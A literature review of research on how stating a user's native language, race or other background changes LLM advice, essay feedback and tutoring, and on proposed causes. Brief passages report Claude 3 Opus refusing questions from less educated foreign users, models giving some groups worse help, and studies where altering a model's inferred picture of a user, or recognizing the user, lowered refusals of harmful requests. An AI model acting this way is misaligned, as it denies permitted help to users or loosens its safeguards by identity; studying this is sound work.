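*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* is the most useful study for explaining the disagreement. Manuel Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 for advice on health, salaries and the law, and signaled race through statements, names, earlier conversations and dialect. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue gave Black users better outcomes than White users and another gave them worse ones. Studies that each tested only one cue could therefore have reached opposite conclusions.

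The researchers found two reasons. One is that some cues are much clearer than others. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99.3% of users with a stated Black identity but only 9.7% of those who wrote in African American English. For Llama, the figures were 99.4% and 14.5%. A model can't apply a stereotype about a group to someone it hasn't connected with that group. But these figures may understate what the models picked up, just as direct questions understated what the smaller Llama model picked up about native language.

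The other reason is that an implicit cue changes more than the user's apparent identity. Dialect alters vocabulary and sentence structure, and an earlier conversation adds a topic and a lot of text. OLMo 2 never identified a dialect writer as Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice. It may have been reacting to the wording without inferring race.

Both reasons help reconcile the dialect studies. Hofmann and colleagues named a race, the kind of word that safety training covers. Bui and colleagues named a dialect, and they suggest that safety work has mostly overlooked dialects. Naming a dialect would then make the category clear without triggering the same caution. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither study described the same speakers both by race or region and by dialect. A direct test would compare "a Black American" with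 "a speaker of African American English" in the same prompt.

### What applies to native language

The four main studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| Study | Attribute stated | Task | Outcome | Result of stating it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Race | Describe a group or a writer | Favorability of adjectives | More favorable than with dialect |
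| Bui and colleagues | Dialect | Compare two writers | Stereotyped choices | Usually more stereotyped than with dialect text |
| Haq and Saldías | Race or nationality | Answer the user | Uncompleted requests | More than without a biography, and most for Black users |
| Weeber and colleagues | Gender, age or race | Answer the user | Advice, accuracy and political stance | More group differences than with names or conversations |

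"Non-native speaker" is most like the dialect labels in that both are about language. But an assistant usually answers the person it has information about, as in the experiments by Haq and Saldías and by Weeber and colleagues. Their results suggest that a stated native language would change answers more often than a few sentences of fluent English from the same person would. We can't tell from them whether the answers would be worse.

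If a user names their native language, such as Arabic, a model might treat that more like a statement about race. In the closest test of a named language, which was on political opinions, *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that asking questions in a language often had a larger effect than describing the respondent as a speaker of it.

Models probably recognize learner English more easily than they recognized African American English in the advice prompts. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, GPT-4o mostly guessed correctly whether students were native speakers, though it had whole essays to judge from. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model from 2026, to guess seven attributes from real conversations. It did better than always giving the most common answer on only two of them. One was English proficiency,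 where its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 70.4, compared with 58.9 for the most common answer. Stating a user's background may therefore add little to a long conversation in learner English.

A learner's mistakes can also change what a request means. Hofmann et al. and Bui et al. ruled this out by using translations. When mistakes do change the meaning, stating the writer's native language might even help, by prompting the model to consider what the writer meant.

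Changing an answer based on the user's background isn't necessarily harmful. A learner of English may want a simpler explanation, although race shouldn't affect a salary recommendation.

The biggest limitation of the four studies is that none tests a user who both states an identity and writes in the matching dialect. Amplification depends on that combination, because a non-native speaker who mentions their background still writes the rest of the message in their own English. Of the experiments covered so far, only the one with crossed labels, by Reusens and colleagues, put a statement and real non-native writing in the same prompt.

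## Feedback and tutoring when the learner's language background is stated

A teacher who knows that a student grew up speaking Spanish can predict some of the student's mistakes in English and explain where they come from, so teaching is the setting where telling a model someone's native language is most likely to help. But in *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), models that were told a student was an English language learner wrote more about spelling and grammar and relatively less about the student's argument.

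The study didn't measure whether students would learn more or less from the changed feedback. Whether the feedback is worse depends partly on what the student needed from it.

### The same essays with and without a learner label

Tan and colleagues took 600 persuasive essays by American eighth graders from PERSUADE, a public collection of student writing. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like landform on Mars is natural. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B commented on passages from each essay. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and Sparks (2026) notes in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race, Gender* that the study left out newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

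The basic prompt told the model to act as a middle school English teacher and write feedback that would "best address the student's needs". For the learner condition, the researchers added one sentence: "The student has an English language learner designation." The essay stayed the same, so a consistent difference in the feedback is an effect of the label. In American schools, this designation marks a student who still needs support with English, so it suggests limited proficiency more strongly than "non-native speaker" does, but it doesn't name a native language.

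To compare the feedback, the researchers calculated a log-odds ratio for each word, which measures how much more likely the word is to appear with the label than without it. They pulled the estimates for rare words toward the frequencies in the combined feedback, so a word that appeared twice in one set and never in the other wouldn't rank highest. They kept words that occurred at least 30 times and differed significantly between the two sets, then removed words about the essay topics and words that stood out for only one model. From the remaining words, they chose the 20 with the strongest association.

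When the prompt labeled the writer a learner, typical words in the feedback included "spelling", "vocabulary", "verb", "tense", "plural" and "mistake". Without the label, they included "evidence", "argument", "claim", "reasoning" and "counterargument". GPT-4o reminded one supposed learner to capitalize "I" and added that this was an important rule of English grammar. When the prompt gave no label, it suggested in one comment that the writer add examples or evidence to strengthen a claim.

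Excluding very common words and topic words, the 20 words typical of the learner condition made up 4.9% of the feedback without a label and 8.7% with the learner label, a 78% increase. Across all the student attributes studied, stating an attribute often affected the wording about ten times as much as the student's true characteristics or the essay did.

The 78% figure is probably a little too high. The researchers chose the 20 words because they were more common in feedback with the label, then counted them in that same feedback, which guaranteed some increase. Choosing the words from the feedback on half of the essays and counting them in the feedback on the other half would have avoided this. The pattern is unlikely to be chance, since 63% to 72% of the top words for the learner label and three similar labels were the same for both essay topics.

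Tan and colleagues conclude that the attention to language took attention away from ideas, evidence and reasoning, but word frequencies can't fully establish this. Suppose a model writes four comments on the argument and two on grammar without the label, then four on the argument and six on grammar with it. The share of comments on the argument falls from 67% to 40%, but the student still gets all four. The feedback could still be less useful, because a 13-year-old might fix six small errors and never get to the argument.

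The word counts also don't show whether the corrections were right. Advice to capitalize a lowercase "i" is just as useful to a native speaker who makes that mistake as to a learner.

The paper's abstract lists students marked by language among those who often got too much praise and too little criticism. The word list for learners doesn't support the claim about praise, because it contains no words of praise, and "strong" and "potential" were less common with the label than without it. The paper's discussion also doesn't list learners among the students who got more praise.

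The study compares how a model responds when it is told that a student has this designation with how it responds when it is told nothing about the student. It has no matching label for native speakers, so it can't show that labeling widens the gap between speaker groups.

Labels for other attributes changed the feedback in different ways, which are not evidence about language background. Students labeled as Black got more praise and more references to collective identity, those labeled as girls got more emotional language, and those labeled as unmotivated got more encouragement. For students with a stated learning disability, the models used simpler words and asked for shorter sentences. However, when the prompt described a student as Hispanic or Latino, the feedback used words such as "English", "vocabulary" and "verb" more than it did for a White student, although the prompt said nothing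 about the student's English.

### How human readers treat the same errors

People can also judge the same errors differently depending on who they think the writer is. In *The detriment that error production creates* (Kirjavainen, Howie and colleagues, 2023), 289 native English speakers in the UK rated the English in a job cover letter signed with a typical English, Swedish or Chinese name. In a separate survey, people had expected Swedish speakers to have much better English than Chinese speakers.

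Some letters had eight grammatical errors, some had eight wrong or misspelled words, and some had no errors. Another 384 people rated Facebook posts with similar errors. The table shows how much the grammatical errors lowered the average rating on a 1-to-9 scale.

| Name on the text | Cover letter | Facebook posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sarah Wilson | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| Astrid Karlsson | 1.09 | 0.58 |
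| Li Xiu Yin | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The drops in ratings for the Chinese name were not statistically significant, and Kirjavainen and colleagues conclude that readers overlooked grammatical errors when they expected weaker English. Wrong and misspelled words lowered the ratings significantly for all three names.

These tests don't compare the names with each other. Based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the difference between the English and Chinese names could be due to chance in either study alone, but probably isn't when the studies are combined.

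These readers focused less on grammar when they expected weak English, whereas the models in *Marked Pedagogies* focused on it more. But the readers were giving a rating, while the models were helping a student revise. Overlooking a missing article may be kind to a job applicant, but it wouldn't help a student who wants to learn when to use one.

### When a different answer is a worse one

Jin and colleagues, who count some tailoring as a benefit and some as a harm, propose asking three things about each case:

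- whether it leaves people better off
- whether it breaks a law, such as a rule against discrimination
- whether people would accept it after discussion, and whether users know about it and have consented

They also call a model misaligned if it fails to adapt when it should, so a tutor that ignores a student's native language is not necessarily fairer.

To test whether learners of English get worse help, one paper used GPT-4 to rewrite 518 essay questions in other styles, including imitation learner English. Seven models then wrote essays in response, which an automated scorer graded. The paper's text reports unequal quality only for Alpaca, a small model from 2023. But in the results for learner English, the p-values are below the paper's own significance threshold for two Vicuna models and slightly above it for Alpaca. It is therefore unclear from this test which models gave learners unequal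 help.

A practical test for a tutor is whether the student has lost any help they needed. Simpler wording doesn't make an answer worse if the facts and steps are the same. An answer is worse if it contains an error, skips a step or addresses something other than what the student asked about.

Suppose a student mentions that their first language is Spanish. The student asks whether "Is important to wash your hands" is correct and how many moles are in 18 grams of water.

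| Part of the answer | Grammar question | Chemistry question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result | Same for everyone: it should be "It is important" | Same for everyone: one mole |
| Explanation | Can change: the Spanish phrase "Es importante" has no word for "it" | Same for everyone: divide 18 grams by 18 grams per mole |
| Vocabulary | Can avoid terms such as "dummy subject" | Can add that the Spanish word is "mol" |
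| Comments on the student's English | Needed, because the student asked | Unnecessary unless the student asks |

In the grammar answer, the learner's native language helps explain why they left out "it". "Non-native speaker" would be much less useful, because the explanation doesn't work for every language. German includes a word for "it" in "Es ist wichtig", so a German speaker who made this mistake would need another explanation.

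A tutor has much less reason to change the chemistry answer. Giving the Spanish term could help, since a student who looks up "mole" in a dictionary may find the word for the animal. But a Spanish-speaking chemist at C2 level wouldn't need the translation or simpler English. Simplification should depend on the student's proficiency or what they ask for, and a tutor can't infer either from their native language. Leaving out the division to keep the English simple would make the answer worse even for a beginner.

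Feedback on a persuasive essay is a less clear case, because the student needs to improve both the English and the argument. In a June 2026 article, *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, Tan accepts that a teacher might reasonably focus on language mechanics for a particular student. She objects that the models applied the same pattern to everyone with the label, whereas a teacher decides case by case, knowing the student.

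Other research suggests that models adapt less than teachers do to a student's work. Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, compared six models with expert teachers in three university writing subjects, including English as a second language. They sorted comments into seven types, such as pointing out mistakes, asking for more detail and explaining the assignment. None of the models matched the way teachers changed their focus between drafts and between stronger and weaker students. A tutor with this weakness that also overreacted to a student's stated native language would be a poor replacement for a teacher's judgment. The models tested included Gemini 2 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, so newer ones might do better.

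### What a native language could add

The best reason to tell a tutor a student's native language is to help the tutor explain transfer errors, mistakes that come from applying the patterns of one language to another. *Ceci n'est pas une explication* (2026) treats explaining such causes as a mark of expert teaching and warns that AI feedback may correct an error without helping the student understand why it happened.

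Information about a writer's native language can also help software find mistakes. *RILEC* (2026), which presents more than 18,000 sentences containing errors influenced by Russian, cites several earlier studies in which this information improved error detection or correction. *Fairness-aware artificial intelligence tutoring for multilingual learners* describes a similar result, in which systems trained on simulated Portuguese speakers' English identified those speakers' typical problems better than general systems did. Better detection should help a tutor, but it doesn't measure what students learn.

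Explaining grammar rules can also help learners, which is a reason not to treat all the extra grammar in *Marked Pedagogies* as harmful. In *Explanations from ChatGPT* (2026), intermediate language learners became more accurate on language tasks when ChatGPT's feedback included explanations than when it didn't. The difference in improvement accounted for about 16% of the variation left after allowing for the other factors (partial eta squared = 0.157). However, these students were working on language tasks, not making an argument about Mars, so the grammar rules didn't distract them from their task. The experiment also didn't compare feedback with and without the learner's native language stated.

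A tutor could also explain things in the student's native language, but research on this has mixed results. *Structural Silence* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Roussel and colleagues with 294 university students, who learned less about both the subject and the language when the material was in a foreign language. It also cites a study by Soosai Raj and colleagues in which students learned a programming concept better from lessons in English and Tamil than in English alone. But *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier* (Prather, Leinonen and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that students enjoy learning programming in their native language but don't learn more.

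The quality of the explanation may also depend on the language. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (2025) cautions that models perform well in English but that their performance varies in other languages. In *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025), hints from the larger tutor model usually worked better in English than in the student's language. But language models also played the students, so the result may reflect the models' ability in English more than how people learn.

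### Studies with programming students

Programming courses are a useful test of tutoring because they don't teach English, but their materials and code often depend on it. In *Leveraging LLM Tutoring Systems for Non-Native English Speakers in Introductory CS Courses*, Villegas Molina, Montalvo and colleagues (2024) followed 61 non-native and 109 native English speakers at a North American university. For five weeks, the students could use CodeHelp, a GPT-3.5 Turbo tutor that gave hints instead of solutions.

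About 60% of each group signed up. Among those, non-native speakers asked an average of 7.3 questions and native speakers asked 9.8, a small but statistically significant difference. Only 25 of the non-native speakers' 269 questions were in a language other than English, and most of those mixed in English programming words. One non-native speaker preferred English because they had learned the material in English and didn't know the terms in their native language. A tutor that automatically switched to the student's native language would have made things harder for them.

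CodeHelp had no information about which students were native speakers. At first it always replied in English, but the researchers had the developer change it to reply in the language of the question. Students could then choose the language themselves, so the tutor didn't have to set it based on a label. Half of the non-native speakers and 54% of the native speakers agreed that CodeHelp helped them learn the course material, but these figures reflect students' opinions and don't measure learning.

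Prather and colleagues asked students to get working code from a model by describing the task in Arabic, Chinese or Portuguese. On the first problem, 27 of the 42 students using Arabic succeeded, as did all 12 using Chinese and 21 of the 22 using Portuguese. Students using Arabic or Chinese often said their native language made it easier to express themselves but that the model seemed to understand English better. The groups can't be compared directly, because the students using Chinese were postgraduates and those using Arabic were writing Java instead of Python. The study also had no group working in English.

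A third system came closer to supplying the learner's language background. In *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students*, Shen, Ai and colleagues (2026) used the system prompt to tell GPT-4 that it was a tutor for non-native English speakers, and that it should answer in both English and Mandarin and explain difficult technical terms in a glossary. This prompt specified how to adapt, unlike the single sentence added in *Marked Pedagogies*.

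Shen and colleagues tested the tutor on 91 questions from a data science course, which they had translated into Mandarin. They judged 84% of the answers correct and helpful, and 77% of the Mandarin translations high quality. The tutor produced a glossary for 64% of the questions. No students used the tutor, and the researchers didn't compare it with a version that lacked the information about its users. The study therefore can't show that bilingual answers help, although they may well do so.

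### The missing comparison

No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured learning with and without a student's language background in the tutor's prompt. *Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI* (2026) tested ten university students who studied English vocabulary with explanations in their native language, but it compared two learning systems rather than two versions of the same tutor with different information about the student.

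The gap in evidence extends beyond native language. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI tutors, found that they can improve learning under some conditions. It found much less evidence about adapting instruction to the learner, and less still about whether students can apply what they learned to new tasks or remember it later.

A useful trial would randomly assign students with the same native language to three versions of a tutor: one given no background information, one told that the students are non-native speakers, and one told their native language. After several weeks, the students would write a new essay without help, and teachers who didn't know which version each student had used would grade its language and argument separately. The concern in *Marked Pedagogies* would be justified if grammar improved but arguments got weaker,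 whereas the extra attention to language would have been worthwhile if both improved.

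## Why a stated background might change the answer

If a tutoring model writes more about grammar when the prompt calls a student a learner, it may be treating the label as a request for grammar help, or it may be acting on a stereotype. These two explanations predict different results for other prompts and models. Researchers have suggested several others, and more than one could be true. Claude 3 Sonnet's switch to Spanish and Claude 3 Opus's refusals to answer less educated foreign users seem to be different problems.

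### The label as a request

A model may treat a statement about the user as a hint about the reply the user wants. If told that the user is a non-native speaker, it may change language, simplify or explain more, and the reply then loses marks if the scorer expects a single letter in English. Reusens and colleagues' prompt asked for an adapted reply, so the model had little to infer. A plain fact about the user can also be enough. In *Marked Pedagogies*, one sentence about the student's designation changed the feedback, although that prompt also told the model to address the student's needs.

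If this explanation is right, a plain fact should usually have a smaller effect than an instruction, and adding "answer in English, with only the letter" should remove most of the drop. Answers that are still wrong even when they are in the right language and format would count against it. The errors that Reusens and colleagues read by hand were mostly failures of language or format, which fits the explanation well.

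Behavior seen in a later Claude model suggests how a user's background could become linked to the language of the reply. During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found a likely cause in training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs could learn to detect faint signs that an English prompt is of Russian origin and to answer in Russian.

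A similar fault could explain Sonnet's switch to Spanish, but that is a guess about a different model's training data. If so, a developer could fix it, and newer models might not have it.

The language of a question can also affect the quality of the answer. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked five open models 20 advice-seeking questions, each in six languages. Another model graded ten replies per question and language. Every model did best in English, and replies in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To check that the judge wasn't simply marking down Hindi, Jain and Chopra translated some replies between Hindi and English. English replies translated into Hindi scored better than Hindi replies translated into English.

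Jain and Chopra changed the language of both the question and the reply, so part of the difference may come from the models processing the question less well. They didn't test Spanish, but Portuguese, its closest relative among the six languages they tested, was in the better group, so Sonnet's Spanish replies may have lost little content. Replies in Swahili would probably lose more.

The replies also differed in cultural context. After translating them all into English, the researchers had a model assign each to a culture, and it usually chose the one associated with the original language, even though the questions mentioned no culture. Such a shift could help someone who wants advice for life in India but mislead an Indian student in Toronto. The experiment doesn't show whether a label in an English prompt would cause the same shift in an English reply.

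### Anchoring and distraction

Reusens and colleagues call the label effect anchoring, a term from research on human judgment. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people who start from a given value adjust their estimates too little. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) adapted one test of this effect for 12 language models. The prompt mentions either 15°F or 85°F, then asks for the highest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica. A model shows anchoring if it gives higher estimates after the higher number.

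Language models also show anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured how numerical anchors shift the probabilities that six open models assign to possible answers. The shifts were mostly toward the anchor, but their size varied a lot between models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) locates the effect in models' early layers. Of the methods tested, having the model reason before answering reduced anchoring the most, but none removed it.

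Unlike the nativeness experiment, these experiments have an anchor on the same scale as the answer. An estimate can move toward 85°F, but choosing B over C doesn't move an answer toward "non-native speaker". Reusens and colleagues describe Sonnet's change of language as a clear anchoring effect, yet the prompt contained no Spanish for the reply to move toward. For the nativeness tasks, "anchoring" is therefore little more than another name for the label effect. It would explain more in essay scoring, where it predicts that the same essay will get a lower score if the prompt states that the writer is at level A2, and a higher one if it states C2.

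Distraction is a better-defined explanation. A model may do worse simply because the prompt contains something useless, a possibility Reusens and colleagues also mention. If so, any irrelevant sentence of the same length should do as much harm as the stated background. Jain and Chopra found something like this when they added random strings to questions about different cultures. Accuracy fell, but it didn't depend significantly on which string they used (p = 0.80).

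That kind of distraction lowers everyone's score without widening the gap. It also can't explain Sonnet's results, since the two labels differed only by "non-". It may well explain why several models did worse with any biography than with none, as with the swimmer who asked about the hovercraft.

A good control would be an irrelevant detail about the user, like the placebo attributes in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), which include height, zodiac sign, house number and favorite color. But that paper's prompts assigned the attributes to the language model ("You are a person of height…"), which was labeling texts, not to a user who wanted help.

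### Stereotypes learned from text

Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite research in which native English speakers perceived non-native speakers as less educated, intelligent, competent and trustworthy. Language models are trained partly on text by people with these attitudes. A model could therefore associate "non-native speaker" with low education and produce the kind of answer that such a person tends to get, or give, in its training text.

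There is good evidence for the association, at least for dialects. When Bui and colleagues named a German dialect, models gave its speakers the jobs that require less education. There is much less evidence for the second step, that the association leads to worse help. A model can contain a stereotype that doesn't affect its answer to a chemistry question.

If low education is the link, stating that the user has a doctorate should shrink the effect. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because the user's country mattered much less when the user was well educated. The effect should also vary with the status of the language. Poole-Dayan and colleagues expect a smaller drop for users from Western Europe than the one they found for Iran, but they didn't test any Western European countries. Similarly, "my first language is Chinese" should cause a larger drop than "my first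 language is Swedish", given what British readers expected of each group's English.

Claude 3 Opus did slightly better for Chinese PhD students than for American ones, which doesn't easily fit this explanation. An equal drop in performance for all native languages would be stronger evidence against it, as would a drop that stayed the same when the model was told the user had a doctorate.

### Training on human ratings

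Developers usually train chat models by having people compare replies and teaching the model to produce the kind they prefer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two ways this training could harm users who seem less expert. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they believe, and the model may then repeat misconceptions to users who sound like those raters. The training may also reward the model for withholding an answer from users if the answer might mislead them.

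Both ideas depend on a step that these experiments don't test. A model can learn from ratings to treat users differently only if the rated conversations contain signs of who the user is and the ratings vary with those signs.

The published scores give some reason to doubt the idea about misconceptions. If it were right, accuracy should drop more on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are popular beliefs, than on SciQ, which tests school science. But Claude 3 Opus's accuracy for the less educated Iranian user dropped about twice as much on SciQ as on TruthfulQA, and Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose for the same user. Withholding fits Claude's results better, since Claude refused many questions from less educated foreign users.

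A native-language label would matter here only if the model took it as a sign of low expertise, so this explanation partly depends on the stereotypes above. It differs from the stereotype explanation in timing, because the effect should be weak in a model that has only learned from text and grow after preference training.

*Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Potes Velasco, Pérez Ladino and colleagues, 2026) cites four studies as evidence that alignment training, including preference training, widens gaps between varieties of a language. That would be a reason to expect a larger baseline gap, but it isn't evidence about the effect of telling the model a user's native language.

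### Caution around identity words

Safety training could make a model more cautious whenever a prompt names a social group. The model might then refuse or hedge more when the prompt contains the words "non-native speaker", but not when the user simply writes non-native English. If so, rewording the label as an ordinary detail, such as "the user learned English at school in Seoul", should weaken the effect.

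Models can infer a user's identity from a conversation even if they rarely state it when asked. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated users who talked to three small open models about stereotyped hobbies, foods and drinks. When these users asked questions like "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. The researchers tested what the models had inferred with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a model's internal activations. With stereotypically Asian topics, the share of conversations in which the probe indicated an Asian user rose from 7.4% to 98.8% for Gemma 2 9B.

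*Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared versions of Llama 3 70B with and without alignment training. Some prompts asked the model to rate a racial association openly, and others, matched in length, word order and content, had it produce associations itself. Alignment made the model less sensitive to race, which increased the implicit bias in the associations it produced. This supports the idea that alignment training changes a model's response to stated identity differently from its response to implied identity, at least for race.

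Another experiment suggests that identity alone doesn't trigger refusals. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered what Llama 3.1 8B internally represented about a user while keeping the text of harmful requests the same. Making the user seem well-intentioned lowered refusals from 98% to 62%. Changing the user's apparent gender had no more effect than a random change of the same size. Their 13 attributes didn't include native language, and refusing harmful requests is different from refusing to explain ovulation. Still, if a language label increased refusals, it might do so by changing what the model infers about the user's intentions or knowledge.

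This explanation is a poor match for the crossed-label experiment, where none of the typical errors looks like caution about identity.

### A guess the model has already made

A label should add little if a long message has already revealed the user's background, but it could turn a weak guess into a near certainty. Sonnet's drop was the same for native and non-native writing, but the fragments were so short that they gave little evidence of the writer's background.

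The best evidence that a model represents a user's native language comes from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of the model to describe its internal activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In five conversations where the model switched language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the new language well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned others. In the conversation where the model switched to Russian, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the user mentioned vodka, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the switch.

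The descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than single claims. They also chose these conversations because the model had switched languages, so we can't tell how often it represented a foreign language without switching. We would need to know that to predict the effect on ordinary answers.

Potes Velasco and colleagues tried a similar method on Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts with one subtle Colombian cue. At the end of the prompt, the descriptions mentioned a nationality for 7 of the 9 prompts with the cue and 2 of the 10 without it, but only one of the nine named Colombia. The sample is tiny, and the end of the prompt was the only one of the four points they checked where the difference was significant (p = 0.023, uncorrected for the four tests).

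Other evidence for internal user models is weaker than it first appears. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and social class from the activations of Llama 2 13B, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier using only the words and letter sequences of the same conversations did almost as well, and slightly better on education (97%, compared with 96% for the probe). The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the model has an internal picture of its users, though it may have one.

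Holmov and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing whether they could change the information as well as read it. They asked three small models multiple-choice questions about the users in real conversations, compressed each model's answers about a user into 128 numbers, and put an edited version back into the model. In one example, changing the user's apparent income from middle to low led to cheaper travel suggestions. Editing one attribute in Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers about that attribute 78% of the time and its answers about the others 37% of the time on average. Stating a user's native language could therefore also affect what a model infers about their education, although the researchers didn't test that pair.

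Their results also suggest that stating an attribute does more than confirm what the model has already inferred. Probes trained on stated attributes had F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) of 0.98 or 0.99 on new statements, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on attributes the models had inferred from natural conversations. The low scores could partly reflect the fixed template of the statements. But *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) also supports this interpretation, since it found that stated race and indirect cues such as language or country involved only partly overlapping neurons.

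When given little information about the user, the three models still assumed that the user was male, European and middle-income, though their confidence was low for every assumption except that the user had good intentions. If Sonnet and Haiku assumed a native speaker by default, this would explain why the native label barely changed their accuracy and only the non-native label lowered it. This is speculation, because nobody has measured those models' default assumptions, and GPT-3.5 showed the reverse pattern.

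A stated background doesn't always replace the model's own guess. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, some simulated users named their group and then discussed topics stereotypically associated with another. For some of these groups, the probe on Gemma 2 indicated the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in 24% to 39%. In the experiment with false sign-offs on learner essays, the stated clue usually prevailed. Which cue prevails seems to depend on the model and the strength of each cue.

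Even a clear internal representation may not affect the answer. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) had Mistral 7B predict how different demographic groups would answer survey questions. The distances between groups in the model's internal representations matched real differences in opinion fairly well, with correlations of up to 0.63. Yet swapping one group for another in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error. Predicting survey answers differs from helping a user, but the result is a reason not to treat what a model represents as evidence of what it does.

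Newer models sometimes act on who the user is. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they recognize the user as a particular AI researcher. The effect varied between models and individuals, and the study was about identity rather than language.

### Prompts that would separate the explanations

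Small changes to the prompt would rule out some of these explanations. The table lists five, with the closest tests so far.

| Change to the prompt | What it would separate | Closest test so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The user is a non-native speaker" instead of "Respond as if…" | Obeying a request from reacting to a fact | Different studies used each kind of wording, with different tasks |
| "The user's first language is Korean" instead of "non-native" | Changing language from stereotypes about status | *StabilityBench* names languages but picks them at random |
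| Adding "Answer in English, with only the letter" | Wrong form from wrong content | Reusens and colleagues gave strict format instructions on most tasks, but didn't compare the same task without them |
| "The user is left-handed" instead of "non-native" | Distraction from a reaction to background | Irrelevant descriptions and random strings, without a nativeness label |
| "The user learned English at school in Seoul" instead of "non-native" | Caution about identity words from use of the information | Similar comparisons for race, with names and dialect |

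The named-language test would be most informative if it also stated the user's proficiency. For example, the prompt could describe one user as a Korean speaker and another as a Swedish speaker, both with C2 English. Replies in Korean and Swedish would mean that the model treated the label as a request to change language. English replies that were less accurate only for the Korean speaker would suggest a stereotype, since both users have the same level of English. If accuracy fell equally for both speakers and for a user described as left-handed, distraction would be enough to explain the drop.

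Prompts alone can't show whether an effect comes from preference training, safety training, or stereotypes in the original training text. Researchers would need to compare versions of one model from different stages of training, as *Aligned but Blind* does for race, but with a native-language label. Until someone does, the explanations based on ratings and identity words remain conjecture for native language, as does the idea that stereotypes lead to worse answers. The request explanation has direct support, but mainly from an experiment whose prompt was itself a request.

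## What the experiments mean for assistants that store user details

In most of the experiments, a researcher typed the user's background into the prompt. In a real assistant, this information often comes from a feature the user set up months ago and has forgotten, and it appears in the prompt alongside many other details.

### How a stored detail reaches the model

Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, compared consumer products in September 2026 and described four ways an assistant can get to know its user:

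- **Memory:** The assistant keeps details from earlier conversations on its own. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all have this feature, and Claude's is on by default for every personal plan.
- **Standing instructions:** The user writes a text once, and the product attaches it to every chat. ChatGPT allows 1,500 characters on its free plan and 5,000 on paid plans.
- **Projects:** A folder has its own instructions and files, which apply only to the chats inside it.
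- **Connected accounts:** The assistant can read the user's email, files or calendar.

A user's native language can reach the model through a standing instruction, a project, or memory, with different consequences. A user who writes "my first language is Polish" in a standing instruction chooses the wording, but the model also receives that sentence before a question about chemistry. In a project for an English course, the same sentence would affect only the coursework. With memory, the assistant writes the sentence itself and may have guessed the language wrong.

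A connected account can reveal a user's native language even if nobody has stored it, for example through emails to the user's parents. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, when ChatGPT's Data plugin queries connected business data, it uses the permissions the account already has. Such permissions limit which files an assistant can open, but they don't stop it from inferring the user's native language from those files.

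### OpenAI's rules for using stored details

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on October 29, 2026. The new version is meant to help models use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, and it has a section on memories, earlier conversations and other context.

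KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article about that section, quotes its rule that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". Other rules in the section also matter for native language:

- The model should separate what the user said from what it inferred.
- It shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user asks it to.
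- A preference inferred from context never outranks an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level of authority.
- If a user asks how the model used stored details, it should answer fully and accurately.

Under these rules, an assistant shouldn't record a user as a Korean speaker because of one request for a translation into Korean. If the user asks for a reply in English, the assistant should reply in English, whatever native language it has stored.

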